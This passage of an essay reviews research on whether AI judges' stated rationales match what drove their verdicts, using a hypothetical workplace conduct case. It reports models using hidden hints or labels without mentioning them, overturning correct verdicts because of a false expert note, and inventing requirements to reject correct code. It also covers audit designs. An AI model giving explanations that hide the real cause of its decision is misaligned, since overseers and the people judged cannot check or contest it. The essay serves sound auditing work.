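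None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They cited the precedent in 61% of opinions and the statute in 34%. This looks like pretext, which is hard to detect from a single decision because each opinion reads like ordinary legal reasoning. The influence of sympathy appears only when somebody compares the judges who received the remorseful defendant with those who received the defiant one, and even then nobody can tell which judges were swayed.

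The judges may also have believed what they wrote, since a judge can feel sympathy for a defendant and still honestly think that the statute settled the matter. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 31 judges. Posner and Saran also acknowledge that some judges could have treated remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent.

GPT-4o's stated reasons were not always a reliable guide to what affected its verdicts either. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges take sympathy into account, precedent no longer had a measurable effect on its verdicts, yet 89% of its rationales still cited it. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks that judges respond to morality and policy as well as to law, it upheld the conviction every time, as before, but gave policy reasons. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar,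 it did respond to sympathy, and like the judges it never mentioned this. According to the paper, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which would be the opposite of the judges' tendency.

Among newer models given the same case, Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect, while Llama 4 Scout responded to both precedent and sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues about the defendant because they had to summarise some of the documents for it. That explanation is weak, because they also report that the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

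The second experiment used a more ordinary case, in which a passenger had been badly hurt in a car accident. The judge had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped part of the damages at $250,000, or of Nebraska, which had no cap. Some of the 61 federal judges were told to use a Wyoming rule, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The others were given a South Dakota standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, here the state where both people lived. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

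Sympathy did not move the judges in this case, so hidden sympathy cannot explain their departures from the law. Posner and Saran caution that judges who departed from the South Dakota standard may have been using discretion it gave them, in which case the 52% overstates their mistakes.

Irrelevant facts sometimes affect models' judgments. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which used Chinese judicial documents, found that changing personal or procedural details altered the output for around 18% of documents, even at temperature 0. When the defendant's gender had a significant effect, models generally treated women more leniently.

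The perfect score in the car case is compatible with the wavering over split appeals. In the car case, one fact settled the matter once the model had identified the test. Many of the split appeals required the model to weigh competing interests, and in those cases it can follow the law faithfully and still reach either result.

### A rule-follower with two hundred rules

A model that sticks to the rules would protect Dana from a judge who dislikes her, but it could also help a manager who dislikes her. Posner and Saran's experiments each gave the model one disputed question and a small body of law. Under a long code, a human resources officer might notice that Dana had technically posted out of hours and overlook it. A strict model would report the breach and leave the manager to decide whether to use it against her. Posner and Saran argue that departures from the rules like the officer's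 can be valuable in judges, because they avoid absurd results.

Rules can also conflict. In the car accident case, two states' laws conflicted, and the models handled it well because the court's own state had a rule for choosing between them. A code of conduct may have no such rule. If Dana's message violates section 4.2 but the clause on good-faith comment protects it, a model cannot work out from the rules which clause should prevail. Its answer may then depend on how it happens to weigh the clauses in that run, or on which one the manager mentioned.

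A model may also never apply the protective clause. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* includes 36 cases in which a customer only indirectly described a situation covered by an exception. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. Dana did not write that she was raising a concern in good faith, so a model that follows the literal reading could find her in breach of section 4.2 every time.

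## Whether the stated reason caused the verdict

The influence of sympathy on the judges in Posner and Saran's war-crimes case could be detected only because different judges received different versions of the defendant. Researchers test language models the same way. They change a cue that should not matter, keep the material fixed, and check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the cue. If the verdict changes with the cue but the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale is unfaithful.

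### Moving the cue and leaving the case alone

Suppose a tester submits Dana's message to a model 100 times with a line stating that HR has already found a breach, and 100 times without that line. The model answers "breach" 80 times with the line and 30 times without it, and every rationale cites her tone. Her tone was the same in all 200 runs, so it cannot explain the difference.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this idea to models that look for the faulty step in a failed task. It moves the cue to another step without moving the fault, and counts how often the judge's answer follows the cue. A judge may also depend on a cue without following it, and then its accuracy falls when the cue moves.

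A fuller test of Dana's case would also change the stated reason, for example by deleting her question about whether anybody upstairs reads the rotas. If the model still finds a breach of section 4.2, the remark it cited did not change the verdict. If it finds a breach only when both the remark and the HR line are present, the remark did affect the verdict, but the rationale is incomplete because it leaves out the HR line. An argument can be sound without having affected the answer, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates these causal questions from soundness, which is whether the reasoning meets the proper standards of logic or law.

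The test can rule out only the cues that somebody thought to vary. It can also miss a real influence when either of two cues is enough to produce the verdict. For example, if the manager's leading question would have produced "breach" anyway, removing the HR line does not change the verdict.

### Hints that models use and leave out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with multiple-choice examples, rearranged so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions where it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues.

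In 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They put hints to the answer in the prompt. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. The exact figures depend on how the answers are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

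*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword count and found references to the hint in 87.5% of the models' working but in only 28.6% of their final answers. The count is a crude measure, because a model can repeat a hint without relying on it. But Dana would normally receive only the final answer, and an employer that discards the working may discard the best evidence of what influenced the verdict.

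Where a cue appears also affects whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, information about a user's preferences. The information came either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and was either stated outright or left for the model to infer from things like emails and notes. They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the preference came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A model's reasoning may therefore show less sign of a manager's influence when he attaches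 an email thread full of complaints about Dana than when he states his opinion in the question.

These results are weaker evidence that the preference caused the answer. Answers matched the preference 43–58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing between two sides at random, so some of the matches in which the preference went unmentioned may be coincidences.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an unmentioned hint is not always a sign of unfaithfulness. A hint can change the model's reasoning steps, and those steps can then produce the answer. The written reasoning would describe the steps correctly and omit only the hint that led to them. This is a fair criticism of tests that only count mentions, but it would not help Dana much, because the omitted hint would be HR's prior finding.

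### Judges that find the right answer and then give the wrong one

Even the newest models have this problem when they gather their own evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the judges had tools to check the work, but a false note that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely but still marked the work as failed.

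A panel of three models compared runs with and without the note. It attributed 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful changes and 75% of Claude Opus's to this kind of deference, in which the judge states the right conclusion in its own words and then overrides it. In the remaining cases, the judges invented support for the note or stopped looking too early. Both Claude models changed their verdicts slightly more often when they investigated longer. This may be because harder cases take longer, but it gives no reason to think that more investigation would have protected them.

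An employee who receives only the verdict and a one-line reason cannot catch this kind of failure, because the contradiction between the judge's findings and its verdict appears only in the full record.

### Labels on two nearly equal summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested both the verdicts and the rationales of five small models, which they asked to choose the better of two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so the two differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

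The researchers kept the texts fixed and changed what the judge was told about them:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: summary 1 carries the label of a language model and summary 2 that of older summarizing software. (For the paraphrases, the second label was actually false.)
- Flip: the two labels change places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that convey nothing about quality.
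- Reveal-after: the judge decides under the flipped labels, then sees the original ones and can revise its verdict.

The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1, out of 1,000 pairs, when asked for a direct verdict and a short explanation.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
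| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judges were not simply favouring one label. All five still preferred summary 1 after the labels were flipped, when favouring one label would have led them to choose summary 2. The presence of any label may have strengthened a preference for the first text, although the researchers state that they randomized the order.

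In the reveal-after results, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts once they saw the original labels. But Mistral and Zephyr had chosen summary 1 every time under both arrangements, so the labels themselves can hardly explain why they changed their answers. They may have done so just because the user corrected them.

To measure the pull of a label, Tapwal and colleagues divide the movement towards the label's side by all movement away from the blind verdicts:

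L / (L + O + T),

where L is the increase in verdicts for the side the label favours, O the increase for the other side and T the increase in ties. A score of 1 means that all the movement went the label's way, even if only a few verdicts moved.

They also examined explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same. One measure, explanation drift, is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two explanations. The similarity is 1 if the representations point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Drift was about 0.75–0.81 for all five models, which the researchers read as substantial rewriting. But by their formula, a drift of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5, which would be extremely unusual for two explanations of the same choice, so these figures are hard to trust.

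The other measure, label alignment, scores an explanation 1 if it is closer to a description of the favoured label, 0 if closer to the other label, and 0.5 if equally close to both. Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25–0.35 and the rest at most 0.10, so none of the averages shows a lean towards the favoured label. The paper's conclusion also lists a measure of fabrication, but its methods do not define one. Neither of the two defined measures checks an explanation's claims against the summaries. The study is therefore much better evidence about verdicts than about rationales.

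### Two attempts to keep labels out

Tapwal and colleagues tested two remedies. In structured reasoning, the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In Proof-Before-Preference (PBP), the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and cannot edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking.

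Each cell gives the number of choices of summary 1, first without labels and then with the original ones.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Structured reasoning | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

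The researchers conclude that structured reasoning amplified the effect of labels, because labels shifted more verdicts when judges used it than when they gave a direct verdict. But judges that gave direct verdicts never declared a tie, so they were already choosing summary 1 about half the time, and fewer of their verdicts could shift. As a share of the verdicts that could shift, the effect was smaller with structured reasoning for every judge except Qwen.

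PBP almost eliminated the shift, mainly because the judges declared ties in 82–94% of pairs. A tie was usually the right answer here, but labels would also have no effect on a judge that called everything a tie. Tapwal and colleagues give no separate figures for PBP on pairs where one summary was clearly better. In a conduct case, a tie would mean "the evidence does not settle it", and PBP would help Dana only if her employer treated that answer as a finding of no breach.

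The researchers acknowledge that they studied only summarization and report no confidence intervals or variation between random seeds. Evidence-first prompts did less well in other tests. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) found that they gave no consistent protection in models that read images as well as text. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a checklist that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 cite evidence for each criterion cut the share of correct verdicts overturned only from 18% to 16%.

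### Counting mentions in the rationale

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested rationales more directly by counting how often they mentioned labels attached to the texts being judged. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. When the researchers swapped labels dating one story to 2025 and the other to 1950, Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first story shifted by 71 points, but its rationales never mentioned the date. On the factual answers, GPT-4o's rate shifted by 30 points, and its rationales never mentioned the date either. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found no rationales that acknowledged the labels, for any judge or label it tested.

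A judge can also mention a factor that has little effect on its choices. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on factual answers, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who searched the rationales for suspicious words would have flagged Qwen for ethnicity and cleared Haiku on dates.

### Asking for reasons can change the verdict

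A rationale may also be false, and asking for one can make the verdict worse. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement, without letting them run the code. The task resembles judging conduct under a rule, except that tests can establish the right answer fairly well. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both, plus a corrected program if the answer was no.

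The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected, first on a set of tasks called HumanEval and then on one called MBPP.

| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 35.9% | 58.5% / 74.1% | 73.2% / 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 34.7% | 23.2% / 35.1% | 34.1% / 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 58.5% | 34.1% / 55.7% | 36.0% / 62.3% |
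| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 74.7% | 86.6% / 91.9% | 84.1% / 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 60.9% | 31.1% / 47.8% | 48.8% / 74.3% |

Asking for an explanation alone made Mistral more lenient, but the longest prompt made all five models reject more correct programs than the shortest one did. On MBPP, GPT-4o's wrongful rejections rose from 184 to 451, while the faulty programs it wrongly accepted fell from 19 to almost none. At least 267 correct programs therefore passed under the shortest prompt and failed under the longest, and GPT-4o blamed the code in its explanations even though the code had not changed.

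All three prompts asked for the yes or no first, as Fox's did, so the request for an explanation must have made GPT-4o stricter before it wrote one. The longest prompt may also have pushed GPT-4o toward "NO", since it gave instructions only for what to do after that answer.

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 wrongful rejections. About 48% claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without an example that would prove it, and 14% added a requirement that the task did not contain. A workplace judge that added a requirement in this way might find Dana in breach for failing to raise her complaint privately, even though the code did not require it.

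Even when GPT-4o rightly rejected a faulty program, its explanation could be wrong. It described the symptom correctly in 95–100% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, but identified the kind of mistake in only 58–71%. Most of these models are old and the programs are short, so the error rates may not apply to current models. It is still worth checking whether a more demanding prompt produces more accusations, as it did here, in any system that asks for "detailed findings".

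### Three things that can be wrong with a reason

A causal test finds some bad reasons and misses others. In Dana's case, the reason could fail in three ways.

| Problem | Example | Can the causal test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rationale is false | It states that Dana insulted her manager by name, but she named nobody | Not by itself. Someone has to compare the rationale with her message |
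| The rationale is true but did not cause the verdict | Her message was curt, but the model finds a breach only when told that HR already has | Yes, if the tester varies the HR line |
| The rationale is true and caused the verdict, but only chosen people face judgment | Forty colleagues wrote similar messages that nobody submitted | No. Someone has to look at the colleagues' messages |

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a true reason that did not decide the verdict. They asked seven models to decide on job applications, loans and university admissions, and changed one attribute at a time. In one pair of loan applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, and discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both decisions. It treated the ratio as an insurmountable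 concern in the rejection, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

A single pair like this could differ by chance, because the researchers ran each version once. But across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which chance would very rarely produce. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Most of the other effects were also a few points, so most decisions would have been the same without the tested attribute. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT was satisfying its user's perceived demand, which would be the same kind of hidden cause.

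The causal test examines the model's reasons, not the manager's, so finding selective enforcement takes an audit across many cases.

### Can a good reason justify a verdict it did not cause?

People often reach a conclusion by hunch and find the argument afterwards. A mathematical proof is valid regardless of why its author looked for it. A defender of automated judging can argue that the same is true of verdicts, and that only the quality of the reason matters.

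A stated reason can justify a verdict, regardless of what caused it, when anyone can check the reason and the rule leaves no choice about the result. A program that gives the wrong output fails its requirement even if the reviewer disliked the programmer. Jin and Chen used such checks to correct models' verdicts without needing to know what had caused them. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on tests. They kept the rejection if the original failed and the fix passed, and usually reversed it if the original passed. The average rate of wrongful rejection on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, though some models accepted slightly more faulty programs.

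A stated reason is a poor explanation when the same facts would support the opposite verdict. The debt ratio could justify either approving or refusing the loan, so it cannot explain why one applicant was approved and the other refused. Dana's message could likewise be read as disrespectful under section 4.2 or as good-faith comment on working conditions. If both readings are defensible, whatever led the model to choose "breach" decided her case, and a rationale that leaves it out omits what she most needs to know. She could write a convincing defence of her tone and still lose because of a line from HR that she has never seen.

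A good reason for finding a breach is also not enough when the employer can choose whether to punish it. Even if the model found Dana in breach for exactly the reason it gives, that would justify the finding but not the decision to dismiss her and keep forty colleagues who did the same.

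## Tests and designs that expose or limit chosen reasons

Rerunning Dana's case without the line from HR tests the model's reasons, but not her employer's choice of whose case to submit. An audit therefore has to test the model's verdicts and also look at people nobody accused.

### Six steps of an audit

The auditor needs the policy, the exact prompt, the same version of the model, and the records of some employees who were never accused.

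| Step | What the auditor does | Fault it can find | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs each case several times unchanged | Verdicts that depend on luck | Published |
| 2 | Changes the order, the wording and who seems to be asking | Steering | Published |
| 3 | Changes a fact that should matter | A model that gives the same verdict whatever happened | Published |
| 4 | Asks separately for the best case for "breach" and for "no breach", and has blind reviewers rate both | Rules that support either result | New proposal, with published relatives |
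| 5 | Compares the rules cited for the same case in different runs | Charges that change from run to run | Partly published |
| 6 | Compares the accused with people who did the same | Selective enforcement | Published for invented comparators; for staff records, a proposal borrowed from the courts |

The unchanged reruns are the baseline for the second step. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, comparing each judge's agreement across rewordings with its agreement across unchanged reruns. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. The largest drop was 0.181, on the task that used an ordered scale, and the next largest was 0.057. Both steps are needed because a judge can become more repeatable while becoming more sensitive to wording, according to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026).

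The auditor should report individual cases as well as averages. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the results on individual prompts changed in an identical rerun, although the overall score was stable. Changes were more likely because the two models compared were almost tied, but borderline conduct cases are similarly close.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) adds two useful checks. It has models judge the same material under strict, neutral and lenient instructions, and counts how many verdicts stay the same under all three. It also has a second model check whether each written critique supports its verdict.

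A model that answered "breach" to everything would pass the first two steps, so the third changes the facts. Priest (2026) did this in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* with three systems that decide consumers' complaints about financial companies. Some edits added a documented bank error, and others made the problem the consumer's own mistake. These edits moved the decisions 49 to 387 times as much as changes in writing style did.

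For the fifth step, *The Stability Trap* (2026) measures how stable a judge's verdicts and reasons are over groups of 5 to 30 runs. Majumdar and colleagues tallied which rules each model cited overall. The remaining task is to record which rule each run cites for each person.

### Asking for both reasons

In the fourth step, the auditor asks a model for the strongest honest case that the conduct broke the policy. In a separate conversation, the auditor presents the same facts and asks for the strongest honest case that it did not. Reviewers who know the policy then read one rationale each and say whether they find it sufficient. They don't know the original verdict or that an opposite rationale exists, because a panel hearing Dana's appeal would normally see only one rationale.

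Nobody seems to have run this test on conduct cases. Suttle and Lillis had models argue both sides of legal disputes, but their law graduates chose the more persuasive argument of each pair, so the results don't show whether each argument would have been good enough alone. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) is closer in one respect, since its participants rated an answer's plausibility after reading a model's argument for or against it.

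As an illustration, suppose an auditor does this for 400 cases and gets these invented results.

| | "No breach" rationale accepted | "No breach" rationale rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "Breach" rationale accepted | 120 | 200 |
| "Breach" rationale rejected | 60 | 20 |

Reviewers accept both rationales in 120 cases, or 30%. In those cases, an acceptable rationale doesn't show which result is right, because the model could have written one for either. A manager who wanted "breach" every time could produce an acceptable rationale in 320 cases. In 120 of those, or 37.5%, there was an equally acceptable rationale for clearing the employee, which she would not normally see.

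Some cases really are balanced, so the 30% is not an error rate. It also depends on the reviewers, and approaches 100% if they accept anything that reads well. The auditor should therefore plant some rationales that misquote the policy and check that reviewers reject them. Persuasive prose can sway reviewers. In one example from *Arguments that Alter Minds*, a model's argument against an answer lowered people's average rating by 3.2 points.

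The results are more useful if the auditor sorts them by rule. If both rationales usually pass under "unprofessional conduct" but almost never do under a ban on posting card numbers, the employer knows to rewrite the "unprofessional conduct" rule.

### Twelve correct verdicts

As a second example, suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 980 of whom have broken some rule. It disciplines 12 of them, and 9 of the 12 belong to a group that makes up 5% of the staff, such as the members of a new union. If the firm had chosen neutrally, the expected number from the group would be 12 × 0.05 = 0.6.

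If union members break rules as often as everyone else, 49 of the 50 are among the rule-breakers. The firm disciplined 9 of those 49, or 18%, and 3 of the other 931, or 0.3%. If it had picked the 12 at random, the chance of picking nine or more union members would have been less than one in a billion.

All 12 rationales can still be correct, because each person did break the rule named. Reviewers might also reject all 12 arguments for "no breach". Only the sixth step could reveal a problem, because it examines the 968 rule-breakers whom the firm left alone.

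The gap between 9 and 0.6 does not prove that the firm targeted the union. Suppose only 40 of the 980 did anything the firm has ever punished, and 25 of those 40 are union members. Neutral selection would then pick 12 × 25/40 = 7.5 union members on average, so 9 would be unremarkable. The auditor therefore has to compare people who broke the same rule about equally badly. Someone who doesn't know which people are union members should decide which cases are alike, because an employer that looks for a difference afterwards will usually find one.

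When real comparators are scarce, an auditor can make artificial ones. Priest had two models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social standing, and told them to keep every fact. On 1,000 fresh complaints, the share awarded money differed between groups by at most half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. Two other models judged that 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites they checked had changed an important fact, but decisions still differed between versions that neither model had flagged.

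### Deciding by precedent

An audit finds faults after someone has built the system. *Case as Judge*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, tries to prevent some of them by taking the policy text out of the decision. *Case as Judge* describes a system that works as follows:

1. Moderators label a library of past posts. Each stored case also has a written reason and its own similarity threshold.
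2. A model called NoteCap turns a new post into a short record with the riskiest passages word for word, the main claim, the topic and the manner of expression.
3. A second model converts the record into a list of numbers, and the system finds the 16 stored cases with the most similar numbers.
4. Each of these cases casts one vote for its own label, but only if its similarity to the new post reaches its threshold. Cases whose harm is only implied have higher thresholds, so that they vote only on very similar posts.
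5. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks a tie. If no case qualifies to vote, a person decides.

If nine of the 16 cases qualify, five labeled "safe" and four labeled "low risk", the post is labeled "safe". When the policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases and relabel them, without changing the models.

The researchers tested this on posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of one individual. These exemptions changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. Each cell below gives precision (of the posts given a label, the share for which it was correct) and then recall (of the posts that should have a label, the share that got it), averaged over the four levels.

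| Method | Original policy | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by precedents | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also looks up examples | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Policy in the prompt, without examples | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

The small drop after the policy change is impressive, but it required relabelling about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases, if the changes were spread evenly. The paper does not report retraining the third method on the new labels too, which would make the comparison fairer.

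Over five runs, NoteCap's records always led to the same five closest cases, so rerunning a case until the answer changes seems pointless. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the records instead, the closest cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of the others. The paper does not test whether rewording the post would change the verdict.

The researchers don't report what the system cost, but they trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts, had 20 expert moderators label the test collection in five rounds, and used a server with 32 high-end graphics chips. The system also needs a large library of cases to perform well. Its average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 83.8% with 40,000 cases but 64.0% with 1,000, and few employers have decided even 1,000 conduct cases.

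Discretion moves to whoever chooses the precedents, their labels and their thresholds. F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5% when near-duplicates made up three-quarters of the library. An employer that wanted messages like Dana's to count as breaches could add 16 near-copies with that label, or raise the thresholds of cases in her favour until those cases no longer affect the result. An auditor can inspect the library, and the system keeps a record of relabelled cases, but Dana would need access to both.

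### When a language model reads the precedents

An employer without 40,000 cases might show a language model the policy and a few past decisions. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using refund, warranty and claim requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes refused. They showed each request with three altered copies of it as precedents, and varied the copies' facts and recorded decisions separately.

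In one request, a guest complained to Airbnb that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved a refund in three of six runs. When it was shown three weak claims as precedents, it approved the refund in none of the runs if those claims were labeled "deny" and in all six if they were labeled "approve".

The table shows the average change in approval, in percentage points, over 65 requests.

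| Model | Labels changed from "deny" to "approve" | Unlabelled strong claims shown in place of weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |

Opus and Sol did not follow the labels, and their small changes in the first column could be chance. But all five models approved fewer requests when they appeared beside stronger claims. For example, ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a flat with no water. Yao and colleagues cannot tell whether the stronger claims help the models see what a request lacks or just lead them to apply a higher standard.

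If this carries over to conduct, an employer could make Dana's message look worse by showing the model unusually courteous messages, even unlabeled ones. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions doesn't reliably remove the effect of labels. With DeepSeek, this instruction reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 29.1.

### A limit on how far bias can move a score

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, keep the language model as the judge and adjust its scores afterwards. In this method, from March 2026, they first alter the material in ways that should not matter, and measure the typical change in the scores, Δ. They then pull every score towards a central value, multiplying its distance from the centre by a factor α, and add random noise. The guarantee is that another alteration of the same kind will move the adjusted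 scores by more than a tolerance τ with a probability of at most δ. In the version they use, this requires

τ > αΔ√(2/δ).

If δ is 1%, the square root is about 14, so the tolerance must be more than 14 times the typical change left after the scores move towards the centre. Any amount of noise up to a maximum satisfies the formula, and less noise keeps the scores more informative. The guarantee therefore comes from compressing the scores, and a judge that gave everybody the same score would satisfy it.

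Limiting how much scores change does not stop verdicts from changing. Suppose a model scores conduct from 0 to 10 and anything above 6 is a breach. Dana gets 6.4 with one layout and 5.6 with another. If the typical change is 0.8, the tolerance 0.5 and δ 1%, α has to be about 0.04. Leaving out the noise, shrinking her scores towards a centre of 5 gives 5.056 and 5.024. These are almost equal, but the same shrinking moves the line for a breach from 6 to 5.04, so her verdict still depends on the layout. If the employer leaves the line at 6, nobody is found in breach.

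Feuer and colleagues calibrated the method against two measured biases: sensitivity to formatting, and the part of a judge's overall score that its scores on the separate criteria could not explain. The second bias matters for rationales because it suggests that something outside the stated criteria influenced the result. But it fits the guarantee less naturally, because it does not measure a change after an alteration.

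On 500 questions from the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, with four older judges, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61–99% with the original rankings, and most combinations exceeded 80%. This measures how well the adjustment preserved the judges' original rankings, but not whether those rankings were right. The paper gives the tolerance as 0.5 in the abstract but 0.05 in the experimental settings.

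The guarantee applies only to the batch of cases tested, and it covers an unmeasured bias only if its effect is no larger than that of the measured ones. A false statement that HR has confirmed a breach could easily have a larger effect than formatting. To cover such statements, an employer would have to include them in the calibration, and an employer that writes them on purpose is unlikely to do that.

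### Rules for the people who run the model

Some safeguards restrict the people who use the model instead.

| Rule | Route to a chosen result that it closes | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the charge before the search | Searching a person's record, or trying prompts, until a breach turns up | Choose a charge vague enough to fit anything |
| Hide identity | Reading the same conduct more harshly because of who did it | Submit only one person's record |
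| Judge everyone, or a random sample | Choosing whom to submit | Choose whom to punish afterwards |
| Log prompts and discarded runs | Keeping only the answer that suits | Do the trial runs on a private account |
| Narrow the code | Finding a provision for any conduct | Keep one catch-all clause |
| Let a human reviewer refuse | Acting on a weak reason because a model wrote it | Overrule the reviewer |

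**Fixing the charge** has the best evidence. In the experiments in *Constructed Criteria*, people chose between men and women for stereotypically male or female jobs. They decided that the job needed whatever qualifications the candidate of the preferred sex happened to have, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When people had to commit to criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

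Researchers can also fix a prompt in advance. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, ask researchers to register their whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody can have tried beforehand. They tested 11 set-ups on questions with known answers, such as whether AI had written reviews that date from 2020. When a set-up produced a false finding with one model, the false finding did not recur with the next model about 73% of the time. In a preregistered test, it did not recur in six of seven cases.

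Luck may explain part of this. In their second task, a set-up succeeded if a model gave the wanted answer for at least 53 of 100 pairs of food diaries. Coin tosses would do that about 31% of the time, so a lucky success would fail to repeat about 69% of the time. The procedure is still useful, because a lucky verdict is no better for Dana than a rigged one. An employer could copy it by fixing the charge and the prompt, then having someone else run them on a model the manager has not tried.

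An employer checking a complaint about rotas may discover something worse, such as theft. The employer should not have to ignore the theft, but it can treat it as a new charge and check other people's records for the same thing.

**Hiding identity** is already routine for prosecutors in California, where state law has required a race-blind first evaluation of cases since January 2025. *Justice without Sight* explains that a prosecutor who knows nothing about the case first evaluates it from redacted documents, and the ordinary evaluation follows. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *blind charging*, software piloted in San Francisco and Yolo County concealed race almost as well as is theoretically possible. This is evidence that the redaction works, but not that it changes prosecutors' decisions. The registry entry for *Blind Justice*, a randomized trial, lists it as still in development.

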